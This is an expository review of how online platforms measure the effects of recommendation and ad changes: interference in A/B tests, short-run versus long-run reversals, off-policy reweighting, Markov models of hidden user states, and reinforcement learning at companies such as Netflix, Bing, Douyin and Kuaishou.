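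Recommendations can reduce the variety of people's habits over time even when a comparison at a single point suggests the opposite. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated shopping and music listening with regular retraining. When they held the rate of following recommendations constant and tracked the same people over time, variety fell under every algorithm. Yet at the end of the simulation, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied habits than people who followed them less.

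### Tests in which both versions learn from the same data

A randomised experiment may not measure such effects on real people accurately, because platforms often combine the data from both groups and train both versions on it. The control version then learns partly from what the new version showed users, and vice versa.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that ranks videos by predicting whether a person will finish them and how long they will watch. In an A/B test, a new version gives more weight to watching time, so it recommends more long videos. The shared training data then contain more long videos, which changes the predictions for both groups. The control group therefore no longer shows what would have happened without the new version.

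In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias and report signs of it in a large commercial recommender. The experiment tested a new version that boosted recently published content, and assigned whole countries to either the new version or the old one. During the test, viewers in control countries engaged more with the boosted content if their country's viewers had previously watched much the same content as those in treated countries. Data from the new version had apparently affected recommendations in countries that did not have it.

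Training each version only on its own group's data would solve this problem, but it leaves each version with less to learn from. If one group is smaller, its version has even less data, which creates another bias. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy that compares two groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out of the comparison. They also tested keeping similar users in the same group, so that less information crosses between versions.

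Si proposes weighted training, which keeps all the data but changes how much each record counts. A separate model estimates the probability that each record came from the new version. Suppose the groups are the same size and a certain kind of recommendation has a 60% chance of coming from the new version. Its weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 when training the new version and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 when training the old one. As in ordinary reweighting, the aim is to recover the data that each version would have produced alone.

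Si compared the methods in a simulation with 1.28 million users per test. The table shows each method's error in estimating how a new version changed the share of short videos. The last column comes from separate tests of two identical versions, where any significant difference is a false alarm.

| Training during the test | Average error, percentage points | Spread between tests (standard deviation), percentage points | False alarms |
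|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions use all the data | 1.8 | 0.2 | 4% |
| No retraining | 1.1 | 0.1 | 6% |
| Each version uses its own data | −0.3 | 1.5 | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 | 0.4 | 45% |

Separate training nearly removes the average error but makes individual tests unreliable. Two identical versions that learn from different people can diverge by chance, and the divergence affects everyone in a group at once. The usual significance test treats users as independent, so the divergence looks like a real difference. Weighted training reduces this problem but still needs a better significance test.

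In the sleep-reminder experiment, the treated and control groups shared data, which probably made the measured effect too small. If the treated users' behaviour changed the control group's recommendations, both groups moved in the same direction. Luo and colleagues expect this bias to be limited because only 10% of users received the treatment and recommendations depend mainly on each person's own history.

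Shared data can also make the worse version win a test. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that this can happen when a version performs badly on its own because it explores too little. During the test, it benefits from the other version's exploration without taking the losses that exploration causes.

Suppose two versions of a system choose between the two ads from the start of the section. Version A tries each new ad on 100 pages, then permanently keeps whichever did better. Alone, it wrongly drops the better ad in 28% of cases and averages about 5.7 clicks per 100 pages. Version B continues to show a random ad on 10% of pages, so it eventually learns which ad is better. It then shows the worse ad on only 5% of pages and averages 5.95 clicks. B is better on its own, but if the two versions share data during a test, A also learns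 which ad is better from B's exploration. A then gets 6 clicks per 100 pages and scores higher in the test. Once the company gives A to everyone, the exploration stops and A starts dropping good new ads again.

Li and colleagues show that the opposite mistake is less of a concern. If a version loses because it explores too much, sharing data does not change which version wins. They suggest watching overall performance as the company gradually gives the apparent winner to more users. If it gets worse, the test has probably picked the wrong version. The drop could come late, however, because even a small group on version B might supply enough exploration for everyone until the company removes that version.

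## For how long is the assumption safe?

Users and advertisers take time to react to a change, and training data takes time to reflect it. Treating every decision as a separate trial can therefore give nearly correct results for the first week but badly wrong ones for the first year. How soon the error matters depends on how quickly and strongly people react.

### An invented example

Suppose a search engine starts showing more ads, and its revenue immediately rises by 10%. (All the figures in this example are invented.) People then gradually become less willing to click, until clicks per ad have fallen by 15%. The fall follows the same kind of curve as ads blindness did at Google, with a time constant of 30 days, which means that about 63% of it happens in the first 30 days. As a multiple of its old level, daily revenue is

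revenue(t) = 1.10 × [1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/30))]

On day 7, revenue is still 6.6% above its old level. The gain disappears around day 28. By day 90 revenue is 5.7% below the old level, and it eventually settles 6.5% below. The gains from the first four weeks outweigh the later losses until about day 68. After a year, the search engine has lost the equivalent of 19 days' revenue.

An ordinary test is slow to reveal this decline because it averages the gain over all its days. A two-week test would show a gain of 6.7%. A four-week test would still show 4.2%, even though the daily gain would have fallen to zero by the last day.

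The next table varies the speed and the size of the reaction.

| Time constant | Final fall in clicks per ad | Daily gain disappears | Total gain used up | Long-run effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 15% | day 9 | day 23 | −6.5% |
| 30 days | 15% | day 28 | day 68 | −6.5% |
| 120 days | 15% | day 112 | day 273 | −6.5% |
| 30 days | 5% | never | never | +4.5% |
| 30 days | 10% | day 72 | day 330 | −1% |
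| 30 days | 20% | day 18 | day 41 | −12% |

The time constant affects how long the gain lasts but not where revenue ends up. If people react four times more slowly, the gain lasts four times as long. Whether the gain eventually becomes a loss depends on the size of the reaction. A 10% gain becomes a loss only if clicks per ad fall by more than one-eleventh, or about 9.1%, because 1.10 × 10/11 = 1. For an immediate gain g, the threshold is g/(1 + g). The size of the reaction also affects the timing, because a reaction only just above the threshold takes longer to turn the gain into a loss.

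A slow reaction is not necessarily dangerous. Pandora's listeners took about a year to react fully to extra ads, but they cut their listening too little to cancel a 10% gain in revenue.

An analyst may not be able to tell from early data whether a change will raise or lower revenue in the long run. With a time constant of 30 days and a final fall of 5%, revenue is up 7.9% on day 14, and some of that gain lasts. With a time constant of 120 days and a final fall of 15%, revenue is up 8.2% on day 14 but eventually drops below its starting level.

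### What platforms usually find

Most people who run these tests worry little about reversals. Sigerson and colleagues report that participants in their workshop largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects have the same sign. The tests they had in mind last from three days to three months, depending on how often people use a service. A 2019 paper covering 13 organisations found that most tests last two weeks or less. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 tests a year, so they cannot run them all for long. At least seven platforms have still tested individual features for three months or more.

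Netflix has published the largest set of comparisons. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,098 test versions from 200 tests of the algorithms that personalise the service. It compares each version's result after 63 days with a forecast based on the first 14 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. None of the forecasts would have led Netflix to launch a version that was significantly worse after 63 days.

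For comparison with the 95%, always predicting "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the versions had no significant effect after 63 days. Agreement about launches was weaker. Of the versions Netflix would have launched based on the forecast, 79% (the same number by coincidence) were also winners after 63 days, and these included only 65% of all the winners. At Netflix, then, the main drawback of deciding early was missing improvements.

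The 63-day result is also an average over the whole period, including the 14 days on which the forecast was based. Such an average can stay positive long after a change has begun to do harm. In the invented example, average revenue over 63 days is still up 0.4%, although revenue on day 63 is down 4.5%. This would not have counted as a reversal in Netflix's comparison.

Zhang and colleagues still have a good argument for short tests. A company that tests for two weeks instead of two months can run up to four times as many tests, and about 53% more tests would make up for the winners that short tests miss. The argument assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the current ones and cost little to test.

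In older work at Microsoft, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues looked for reversals caused by novelty or primacy effects (*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, 2012). A novelty effect occurs when people try something because it is new and then lose interest. A primacy effect occurs when people used to an old design need time to learn the new one. The researchers found no test in which either effect turned a significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. More often, a significant effect grew in its original direction.

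Sigerson and colleagues quote this finding without its restriction to novelty and primacy. The restriction matters because people can also lose trust in a service whose quality has dropped, which is neither a novelty effect (curiosity about a new feature) nor a primacy effect (practice with a new design).

Kohavi and colleagues also explain why engineers often think they see a reversal coming. In one test where both groups had the same version, the measured effect started well below zero and climbed steadily for four days, as if people were getting used to a change. Early results are so noisy that, even with no true effect, the first day's figure has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that contains 95% of results after three weeks. As more data come in, the figure drifts back towards zero, which looks like a trend.

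### Where the sign changed

The best-known reversals concern the quality of what people see or how often a service interrupts them. Sigerson and colleagues list several, two of which they took from an earlier workshop paper, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024).

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Bing made its search results worse | visits rose for three days | visits significantly lower after almost two weeks |
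| YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos | watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | watch time higher after three months |
| Facebook removed quality checks from some users' feeds | posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | time spent fell at first | time spent higher after a year |

The Bing result comes from the most detailed account, *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013). The study enrolled 2.2 million users in early 2011 and gave about half of them an older, worse ranking algorithm for 47 days. In one search for "yahoo email", for example, that algorithm put Yahoo's general home page first, followed by two largely irrelevant pages.

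On the first day, people with the worse algorithm made over 2% more distinct searches per visit (a run of searches that ends after half an hour of inactivity), because they had to rephrase their questions. The number of visits per person also rose for three days. Then they began to come back less often, and over the whole test they used the search engine on 0.3% fewer days.

This average is small partly because many people never saw a noticeably worse page. Song and colleagues also followed about 5,000 people in each group who first made one of roughly 450 badly affected searches after the third week. Among those with the worse algorithm, visits fell by 5% within a few days and by as much as 20% at the lowest point. These people also turned to easier searches, such as typing the name of a website they wanted to open. The researchers think these users had stopped trusting the search engine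 with harder questions.

Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug at Bing that showed people very poor results. Searches per person rose by more than 10%, and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people searched again and clicked on ads instead of the results. An analyst who looked only at revenue would have recommended keeping the bug. Kohavi and colleagues recommend judging a search engine mainly by visits per person.

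They call the extra revenue a short-term improvement, which is plausible, but do not report that it later disappeared. By the rule from the invented example, a 30% gain disappears only if people use the service 23% less. In Song and colleagues' test, which involved a different problem, even the badly affected users reduced their use by slightly less than that at the worst point. A search engine could perhaps earn more from bad results for a long time while its users slowly left.

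The effect of a bad experience can also outlast the test. Kohavi and colleagues kept tracking the groups after all users had returned to the same version. After one 47-day test, the groups differed in visits per person for about three weeks. When a bug had given one group a very bad experience, the difference had not fully disappeared three months later.

These after-effects also damaged other tests, because Bing reused its groups of users. A new test could start with one group already annoyed by an earlier test. Repeating the tests on other users made many of the surprising results disappear. Kohavi and colleagues recommend reassigning users to groups before every test.

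The evidence from YouTube and Facebook is thinner. YouTube's figures come from a company executive quoted in a book, who said that watch time recovered and then rose but did not say by how much. Facebook's test gave randomly chosen users feeds without many of the usual quality checks. The most important checks pushed down clickbait and pages that exist mainly to show ads. The first month's results come from an internal document, and the second year's come from a book published in 2023.

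Two years is also long enough for the rest of the product to change. Sigerson and colleagues warn that many long tests measure the effect of a series of updates, because engineers keep working on the version everyone else uses. Some of the later fall in activity on Facebook may have come from improvements that the group without quality checks never received.

Sigerson and colleagues give the direction of the change for Facebook's notifications but not its size. Meta (2022) reports a milder result from Instagram. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications by choosing the people and messages for which a notification would make the most difference, and engagement did not decline.

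The early effects on YouTube and Facebook were half a percent or less, so a small reaction was enough to reverse them. A gain of 0.4% disappears if people use the service 0.4% less. Large early effects are much harder to reverse, although they can shrink a lot.

### Which changes are risky

Sigerson and colleagues say reversals are more common with changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some pricing experiments. Facebook's experience with notifications suggests the same is true of anything that interrupts people.

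In most of these cases, what produces the early gain also drives people away later. Clickbait gets clicks because it promises more than it delivers, poor search results cause more searches, and an unnecessary notification still makes some people open the app. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe often found that posts with high predicted engagement were lower in quality, especially posts about politics and health. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking the rules attract more engagement even when people say afterwards that they don't like them.

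In pricing, by contrast, a test's result can reverse without anyone changing their habits. Airbnb found that short and long pricing tests can give different results because the best price for a night depends on how far away the night is. For example, a rule that keeps prices higher may lose early bookings in the first weeks and make up for them with late bookings after the test ends. An analyst who waited until every night in the test had passed would see the true effect.

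Confused users can also make a change look successful at first. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's news page, msn.com, that replaced a button for the Outlook.com website with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the page as a whole rose by 4.7%. The extra clicks on the button faded quickly over the following days. The researchers believe that people kept pressing it, hoping it would work as before. Clicks on the neighbouring button rose by 27%, probably because people were checking whether that one had changed too.

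The changes in the Netflix tests were more ordinary, and all were to one company's recommendations. The tests are good evidence that two weeks is usually enough to avoid launching a harmful change of that kind, but they provide little evidence about ads, notifications or prices.

### Tests that ended too soon

Microsoft stopped the msn.com test early to spare its users, so nobody knows whether total clicks would have ended up below their old level. Many tests end this way, so it is hard to tell how common reversals are.

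Workshop participants thought that published work exaggerates the number of reversals, because surprising results are more interesting to write about. They are probably right. Researchers rarely write papers about a change that raised visits by 0.2% in both the first week and the first year. The same few stories from YouTube, Facebook and Bing also turn up repeatedly, so counting mentions would overestimate the number of cases.

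Companies also miss reversals because of how they run tests. Kohavi and colleagues advise engineers to stop a test if its results are significantly negative after a couple of weeks. YouTube's change was still reducing watch time after three weeks, so a team that followed this advice could have dropped the change and never seen the recovery. The opposite mistake is just as hard to notice, because if a company gives everyone a change that looks good after two weeks, it no longer has a control group to show whether the change later did harm.

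Sigerson and colleagues add that teams usually stop ordinary tests that show very large effects in either direction, and tend to reserve long tests for the most important changes. Platforms are especially quick to stop obviously bad changes, so they know less about how negative effects develop than about how positive ones do. The Netflix comparison has a similar gap because it needed results from day 63, which excluded tests that ended sooner.

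Selective publication makes reversals look more common than they are, early stopping makes them look rarer, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce and call for researchers to catalogue how the effects of both ordinary and major changes develop. A convincing catalogue would need a random sample of tests, including apparent failures, that companies kept running for a year. Until one exists, it is reasonable to call reversals within two months rare for ordinary changes, but for longer periods that claim rests largely on the experience of people in the industry.

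### When only the size changes

An effect can keep the same sign but change enough in size to make a decision wrong. Pinterest ran a test for more than a year on badges, the small markers that show there is something new in an app. Badges at first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the increase later shrank to 2.5%. Anyone who planned around the early figure would have expected almost three times the later increase.

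Other effects grow over time. When YouTube tested a more varied selection of videos on its home page for over four months, the increase in daily viewers grew during the test. Facebook showed some people a mostly chronological feed in 2018, and after ten days they were spending 3% less time there. Their time on Facebook was still falling when the test ended. Similar experiments in 2020 reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The 2018 and 2020 experiments also differed in other ways, so their length explains only part of the gap between their results.

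Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that Facebook made more money without the ranking algorithm in what seems to be the same 2018 test, which involved 0.05% of users. This resembles the start of the invented example, where revenue is higher and a measure of use is falling. The test ended before anyone could see whether the extra revenue would last.

Daily use seems to react particularly slowly. Participants in the 2026 workshop estimated that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows the usual exponential curve, a one-week test captures only 15% of its final size.

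This matters most when a company has to weigh one effect against another, which Sadeghi and colleagues say happens often. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a one-week test of a new ranking shows revenue up 1% and daily users down 0.3%. A manager might accept that exchange. The test got the direction of both effects right, but if the first week shows only 15% of the final loss, the company will end up with 2% fewer daily users, and the manager might well have refused that exchange.

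Engineers can plot the effect over time and extend the test until the effect levels off, but Sadeghi and colleagues show that the trend can be hard to see. In the msn.com test, the margins of error for total clicks were so wide that the first day's result overlapped with almost every later one. Grouping people by how many days they had used the new version made the decline clearer, but the people with the most days were probably also the most loyal users, who may react differently from everyone else. The researchers recommend a formal statistical test for user learning, and a longer experiment if it finds any.

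Small losses can also add up across many changes. According to Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?*, the company has found that some changes that looked good individually had a negative effect when combined over several months. It found this by keeping a group of users without any of the changes. The page gives no figures, but as a hypothetical example, if each of twenty changes raises clicks but reduces visits by 0.2%, together they lower visits by almost 4%. A test of any single change would probably be too small to detect the 0.2% loss.

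## Why not model the whole sequence of decisions?

The most direct way to count effects that build up over time is to drop the isolation assumption and treat everything one person sees as a single trial. Bottou and colleagues consider doing this by linking many copies of their page equations. They judge it relatively easy to model all the auctions in a thirty-minute web session together, but practically impossible to model several weeks of them. They give no supporting calculation, but the settings of their reserve-price experiment provide enough information to do one.

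### How the weights multiply

In that experiment, Bing drew a new random reserve multiplier for every page, so an analyst could reweight single pages to estimate the effect of an 18% cut. To estimate how people would behave after seeing lower reserves on ten pages in a row, the analyst would have to weight each sequence by the product of its ten page weights. Ten weights of 1.3 multiply to almost 14, while ten weights of 0.7 multiply to 0.03, so a few sequences dominate the estimate.

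The mean squared weight measures how uneven the weights are. For one page it is

exp((ln 0.82)² / 0.3²) ≈ 1.55

The effective sample size is the number of pages divided by this figure, so it is about 14 million for the experiment's 22 million pages. For a sequence of n pages, the mean squared weight is 1.55ⁿ. The table shows what would happen if the 22 million pages formed sequences of equal length, each seen by one person, with the cut applied throughout. These sequences are hypothetical, because Bing assigned pages to the experiment one at a time.

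| Pages per sequence | Number of sequences | Mean squared weight | Effective number of sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 million | 1.55 | 14 million |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 80 | 28,000 |
| 20 | 1.1 million | 6,300 | 170 |
| 30 | 733,000 | 500,000 | 1.5 |

This method still works for someone who makes ten searches in half an hour, but for someone who makes ten searches a day, it becomes impractical by the third day. For sequences of 100 pages, the analyst would need about 10²² sequences to match the precision of a thousand unweighted ones.

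The calculation assumes that the search engine randomises every page independently and that the analyst uses no other knowledge of the system. Other knowledge helps a little. For example, many result pages have no eligible ads, and Bottou and colleagues give these a weight of exactly one because they would look the same with any reserve. If half the pages in every thirty-page sequence were like this, the effective number of sequences would rise from 1.5 to about 1,000. With the same proportion in sixty-page sequences, it would be below one.

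Studying a smaller change also has limited benefit because its effect is harder to detect. With a 2% cut, even 100-page sequences would keep an effective sample of about 140,000, but the effect would be only about a ninth as large, so detecting it would take roughly 80 times as many sequences.

The search engine can avoid this problem by randomising people instead of pages. If it draws one multiplier per person and keeps it, each person's history has a single weight, and the mean squared weight stays at 1.55 however long the history is. But this amounts to running an experiment for months. The data also cover only reserves that stay fixed for each person, so the analyst could not use them to evaluate a rule that lowers reserves for people who have recently clicked on an ad.

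### What a recorded state would make possible

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, gave this problem its name and proposed a way around it. The curse of horizon is the exponential growth in variance that can occur when an estimate multiplies probability ratios over a long sequence. Their solution relies on the state in a Markov decision process, which summarises everything about the past that matters for the future. Two people in the same state are interchangeable, however they got there, so the analyst can weight states instead of whole histories:

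weight = [d\*(s) / d(s)] × [π\*(a | s) / π(a | s)]

Here d(s) is how often state s occurs in the logs, and π(a | s) is how often the system chose action a in that state. As before, an asterisk marks the new policy.

In an invented example, a search engine's users are either trusting or wary. The engine shows many ads on a random half of its pages and few ads on the rest. A page with many ads makes 20% of the trusting users who see it wary, and a page with few ads makes 10% of them wary. A wary user has a 10% chance of becoming trusting again after any page. The next table gives clicks per 1,000 pages.

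| User | Many ads | Few ads |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 100 | 92 |
| Wary | 40 | 32 |

During the experiment, trusting users see 40% of the pages. If the search engine always showed many ads, that share would settle at a third and the engine would get 60 clicks per 1,000 pages. If it always showed few ads, the share would settle at a half and the engine would get 62 clicks per 1,000 pages. Showing many ads is therefore slightly worse in the long run, even though it adds eight clicks per 1,000 pages for each kind of user.

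To estimate the first of these results by weighting whole histories, the analyst would need sequences in which every page had many ads, and only about one thirty-page sequence in a billion would qualify. If the log records who is trusting, the analyst can instead use every page with many ads. Each such page gets a weight of 1.67 for a trusting user and 2.22 for a wary one, and the weighted average is 60 clicks, which is the correct value. These weights do not grow with the horizon.

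The analyst has never seen the search engine show many ads all the time, but can use the logged changes in users' trust to work out what share of users would be trusting if it did. That share, x, settles where as many people lose trust as regain it, so 0.2x = 0.1(1 − x), and x is a third. Liu and colleagues solve the same kind of balancing problem for systems with too many states to count.

The paper's simplest example is a circle of states, with one policy that mostly moves clockwise and another that mostly moves counterclockwise. If each policy makes its preferred move 60% of the time, reweighting 100 steps from one policy to the other gives a mean squared weight of about 5 million. But both policies visit every state equally often, so the first factor in the formula is always one. Reweighting states and single moves instead gives a mean squared weight of only 1.17.

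### The state that nobody records

A search engine's log contains queries, ads and clicks, but not trust. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the user with two equations:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, rₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, rₜ)

Here x is the user's internal state, r is what the system recommends, and y is what the user does. The platform chooses r and sees y, but it never sees x.

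If the log in the invented example did not record trust, a plain comparison would show 64 clicks per 1,000 pages with many ads and 56 with few. The analyst would report a gain of eight clicks when the long-run result is a loss of two. The analyst could not reliably infer trust from clicks either. A trusting user who sees ten pages with many ads has a 35% chance of clicking on nothing, and a wary user has a 66% chance. Ten pages without a click therefore only about double the odds that a user is wary, and many users would have changed state by then.

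The analyst could instead treat a user's entire history as the state. Bottou and colleagues point out that any structural equation model with discrete variables can become a reinforcement learning problem if the state is defined intricately enough. But hardly any two users have the same history, so the analyst would again have to compare whole sequences.

### Accepting a small error

Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, propose a compromise between ignoring later effects and estimating them in full. Their difference-in-Q's method compares decisions within an ordinary randomised experiment, but counts the rewards that follow each decision as well as its immediate result. It is named after the Q-function, which is the expected total reward from taking an action now and then continuing as before. When the process has no end, the method measures later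 rewards relative to their long-run average so that the total stays finite.

In the invented example, "continuing as before" means that the search engine keeps choosing at random between many and few ads. Showing many ads on one page immediately brings eight more clicks per 1,000 pages. It also raises trusting users' risk of becoming wary by ten percentage points, and since 40% of users are trusting, another 4% of all users become wary. Wary users make 60 fewer clicks per 1,000 pages, and the difference lasts for the equivalent of four pages. The later loss is therefore 0.04 × 60 × 4 = 9.6 clicks per 1,000 pages, and the estimated long-run effect is 8 − 9.6 = −1.6 clicks per 1,000 pages.

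The correct answer is −2, so the estimate is slightly wrong but has the right sign, while the plain comparison gives +8. The error remains because the later pages come from the experiment's mixture. If the search engine always showed many ads, fewer users would be trusting in the first place.

Farias and colleagues derive the method from a Taylor series, which approximates a quantity by adding successively smaller corrections. The plain comparison is the starting term, and the difference in Q's includes the first correction. More corrections would reduce the bias further but increase the variance. In the table, δ is the most that the tested change can shift the probabilities of the next state. The last column is for the researchers' example of a rental market with N homes.

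| Method | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | proportional to δ | does not grow with N |
| Difference in Q's | at most proportional to δ² | proportional to N |
| Any unbiased estimate | none | exponential in N |

A plain comparison can be badly wrong in this market because a change that leads some customers to book also leaves fewer homes for later customers. The bias can be as large as the effect. Farias and colleagues simulated a market of about 5,000 homes in which the true effect was 1.5%. Their method had a smaller overall error than the alternatives at every experiment length they tried. One alternative, a design that also assigns homes to groups, could do better in other simulations when demand far exceeded supply. *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues* (2026) extends the method to waiting lines, where the order in which a business serves people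 affects how long later arrivals wait.

### Thirty minutes on Douyin

The 2022 version of the method has to estimate a Q-value for each state, so hidden states are still a problem. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement in a version for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. This version adds up everything that happens from a given video to the end of the viewer's session and compares these totals. The totals reflect any change in the viewer's mood or attention, so nobody has to record it.

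Douyin wanted to test a feature that lets creators broadcast in high definition. It had to assign the feature to creators, so a viewer could encounter both versions in one session. Suppose a viewer has 30 minutes and watches an ordinary video for 15 minutes but a high-definition one for 20, stopping midway if time runs out. A plain comparison of viewing time per video would suggest that the feature increases viewing, although the viewer always leaves after 30 minutes. The new method uses the total viewing time from the first video onward, which is 30 minutes in either case, so it correctly finds no effect.

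Simple totals vary a lot from session to session, so the researchers also predict the total from the information the platform does have, and use the real data to correct the prediction. This reduced the variance by 95% compared with using the totals alone. They implemented the method on Douyin's experimentation platform and evaluated it in a large simulator, where it reduced the mean squared error by 99% compared with the best alternative. The bias of the plain comparison was at least nine times the true effect. A simulator is useful because the true effect is known, but it includes only the reactions its designers built in.

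The method works at Douyin partly because sessions end. The researchers treat each session as an independent draw, so if a feature makes someone less likely to open the app tomorrow, the estimate does not include that effect. They assume that sessions, rather than single videos, are isolated from one another, much as Bottou and colleagues suggested for half an hour of searches.

Extending the totals to several months would weaken the guarantee. The bound on the bias depends on (δH)², where H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of decisions over which an effect lasts. In the invented example, δ is 0.1 and H is about 4, so δH is 0.4. One extra ad on a search page changes a user much less, so δ is far smaller, but if the effect lasts for thousands of pages, δH can still exceed one, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

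Another limitation is that users in these experiments see a mix of good and bad pages. Suppose people lose trust only after ten bad pages in a row. If an experiment makes half of all pages bad at random, a given run of ten pages has about a one in a thousand chance of being all bad. The data would contain few cases of lost trust, so a method based on small corrections could not reliably predict what would happen if every page were bad.

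### An ad auction with a memory

A system can use the same mathematics to help choose its actions as well as estimate their effects. Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, turn Google's findings on ads blindness into a Markov decision process. The state is a single number c, the user's tendency to click on ads. After each auction, c changes at random, with probabilities that depend on its old value and the ads the user saw.

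The researchers prove that the auction with the highest long-run revenue shows the set of ads that maximises

c × (sum of the ads' virtual values) + γ × (V with these ads − V with no ads)

as long as the result is positive. If no set of ads gives a positive result, the auction shows none. An ad's virtual value is the advertiser's value for a click minus an allowance for the fact that the search engine doesn't know this value. V is the expected future revenue from the user under the best policy, and γ, which is below one, discounts the future. The first part of the formula is the standard rule for maximising revenue from one auction. The second part corrects it for the effect on the user.

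Suppose advertisers' values are spread evenly between $0 and $1, so an ad's virtual value is twice its value minus $1. A misleading ad is worth $0.90 per click to its advertiser and an honest ad $0.70, so their virtual values are $0.80 and $0.40. If the user clicks either ad 10% of the time, the standard scores are 8 and 4 cents, and the misleading ad wins. Now suppose the misleading ad lowers future revenue by 6 cents and the honest ad raises it by 2 cents. The corrected scores are 2 and 6 cents, so the honest ad wins. Its advertiser pays $0.50 per click, the lowest value at which it would still have won.

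A good ad makes the user more willing to click on later ones, so the search engine may even show a good ad with a negative virtual value, which an ordinary revenue-maximising auction would reject.

The model is tractable because it leaves out a lot. It assumes that advertisers care only about the current auction and that the search engine knows c. It also has no separate variable for how often a user returns, so it would poorly describe Pandora's listeners, who mostly reacted to extra ads by returning less often or not at all.

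Cai and colleagues also offer an algorithm for search engines that don't know how ads affect users. It assumes the search engine can observe, as often as necessary, how a user in any given state responds to any set of ads. A simulator allows this, but nobody can put real people into a chosen state on demand. The number of observations that guarantees a good result grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁶. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the horizon ten times longer, multiplies that number by a million, though fewer observations may be enough.

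### Reinforcement learning on live platforms

Reinforcement learning trains a system to choose actions that lead to high total reward over a sequence. YouTube had tried two versions of it by 2019. One used a policy gradient, which makes a recommendation more likely if good results tend to follow it. Because an older policy had produced the training data, this version needed a correction. The full correction multiplies probability ratios for the recommendations in a sequence, but YouTube used only the ratio for the current recommendation, which limited the variance but added some bias. The other version, SlateQ, estimated the long-term value of a whole list of videos from the values of the individual videos. It assumed that people choose at most one video from a list and that only this choice affects what happens next.

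De Pasquale and colleagues still describe policy-gradient recommenders as "largely experimental" in 2026, although some live tests of reinforcement learning have been very large. *RecoMind* (2025) trains a video service's recommender to maximise satisfaction within one session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) follows the relationship between one user and one creator over time and tests the method on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou.

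Other systems take later behaviour into account without optimising a policy over the whole sequence. Also at Kuaishou, *SWIM* (2026) uses data about whole sessions to choose the best of about 70 possible lists of videos. At Pinterest, where people collect images called pins, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) trains a model to predict whether people will return to pins they saved. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) rewards Pinterest's recommendations for what people do afterwards, such as downloading another pin later in the session.

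| Source | Later behaviour it considers | Live test | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RecoMind* | the rest of a session | 40 million users | 8.85% more videos watched |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | one user's relationship with one creator | 20% of users, November to December 2024 | 0.021% higher weekly retention |
| *SWIM* | a session | 5% of traffic for 7 days | 0.048% higher 7-day retention |
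| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | returns to saved pins within a week | about 12 million users per group for two months | 1.18% more clicks on revisited pins within 7 days |
| Wang and colleagues | later actions in a session | 1.5% of traffic for 3 to 4 weeks | 0.1% more weekly users |

The large gain at the top of the table is in viewing within a session, which the system was trained to increase, and does not show that people came back more often. The gain at Pinterest is in revisits, which are also close to what that system was trained to increase. In tests that measured whether people returned to the service, the gains were 0.1% or less. For *SWIM*, the margin of error runs from 0.01% to 0.09%.

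Small percentages can matter on a large platform, but not as much as the Kuaishou researchers suggest when they equate a 0.02% gain in retention with millions of additional users. Kuaishou has over 400 million daily users, and 0.021% of 400 million is 84,000.

Only *RecoMind* compares reinforcement learning directly with a system that maximises the immediate reward. The others compare a new system with whatever the company used before, so some of the gain may come from better predictions rather than a longer horizon. None of the tests ran for more than about two months, so they cannot show whether the gains last.

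Reinforcement learning does not always involve a long horizon, either. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. It used reinforcement learning but rewarded suggestions for getting clicks. In a 30-day test, 7-day retention rose by 3.73%, far more than in the tests at Kuaishou. That increase is the effect of the entire new system, including the language model that writes the suggestions. For a separate ten-day test of the daily reinforcement learning updates, the paper reports increases only in clicks and page views.

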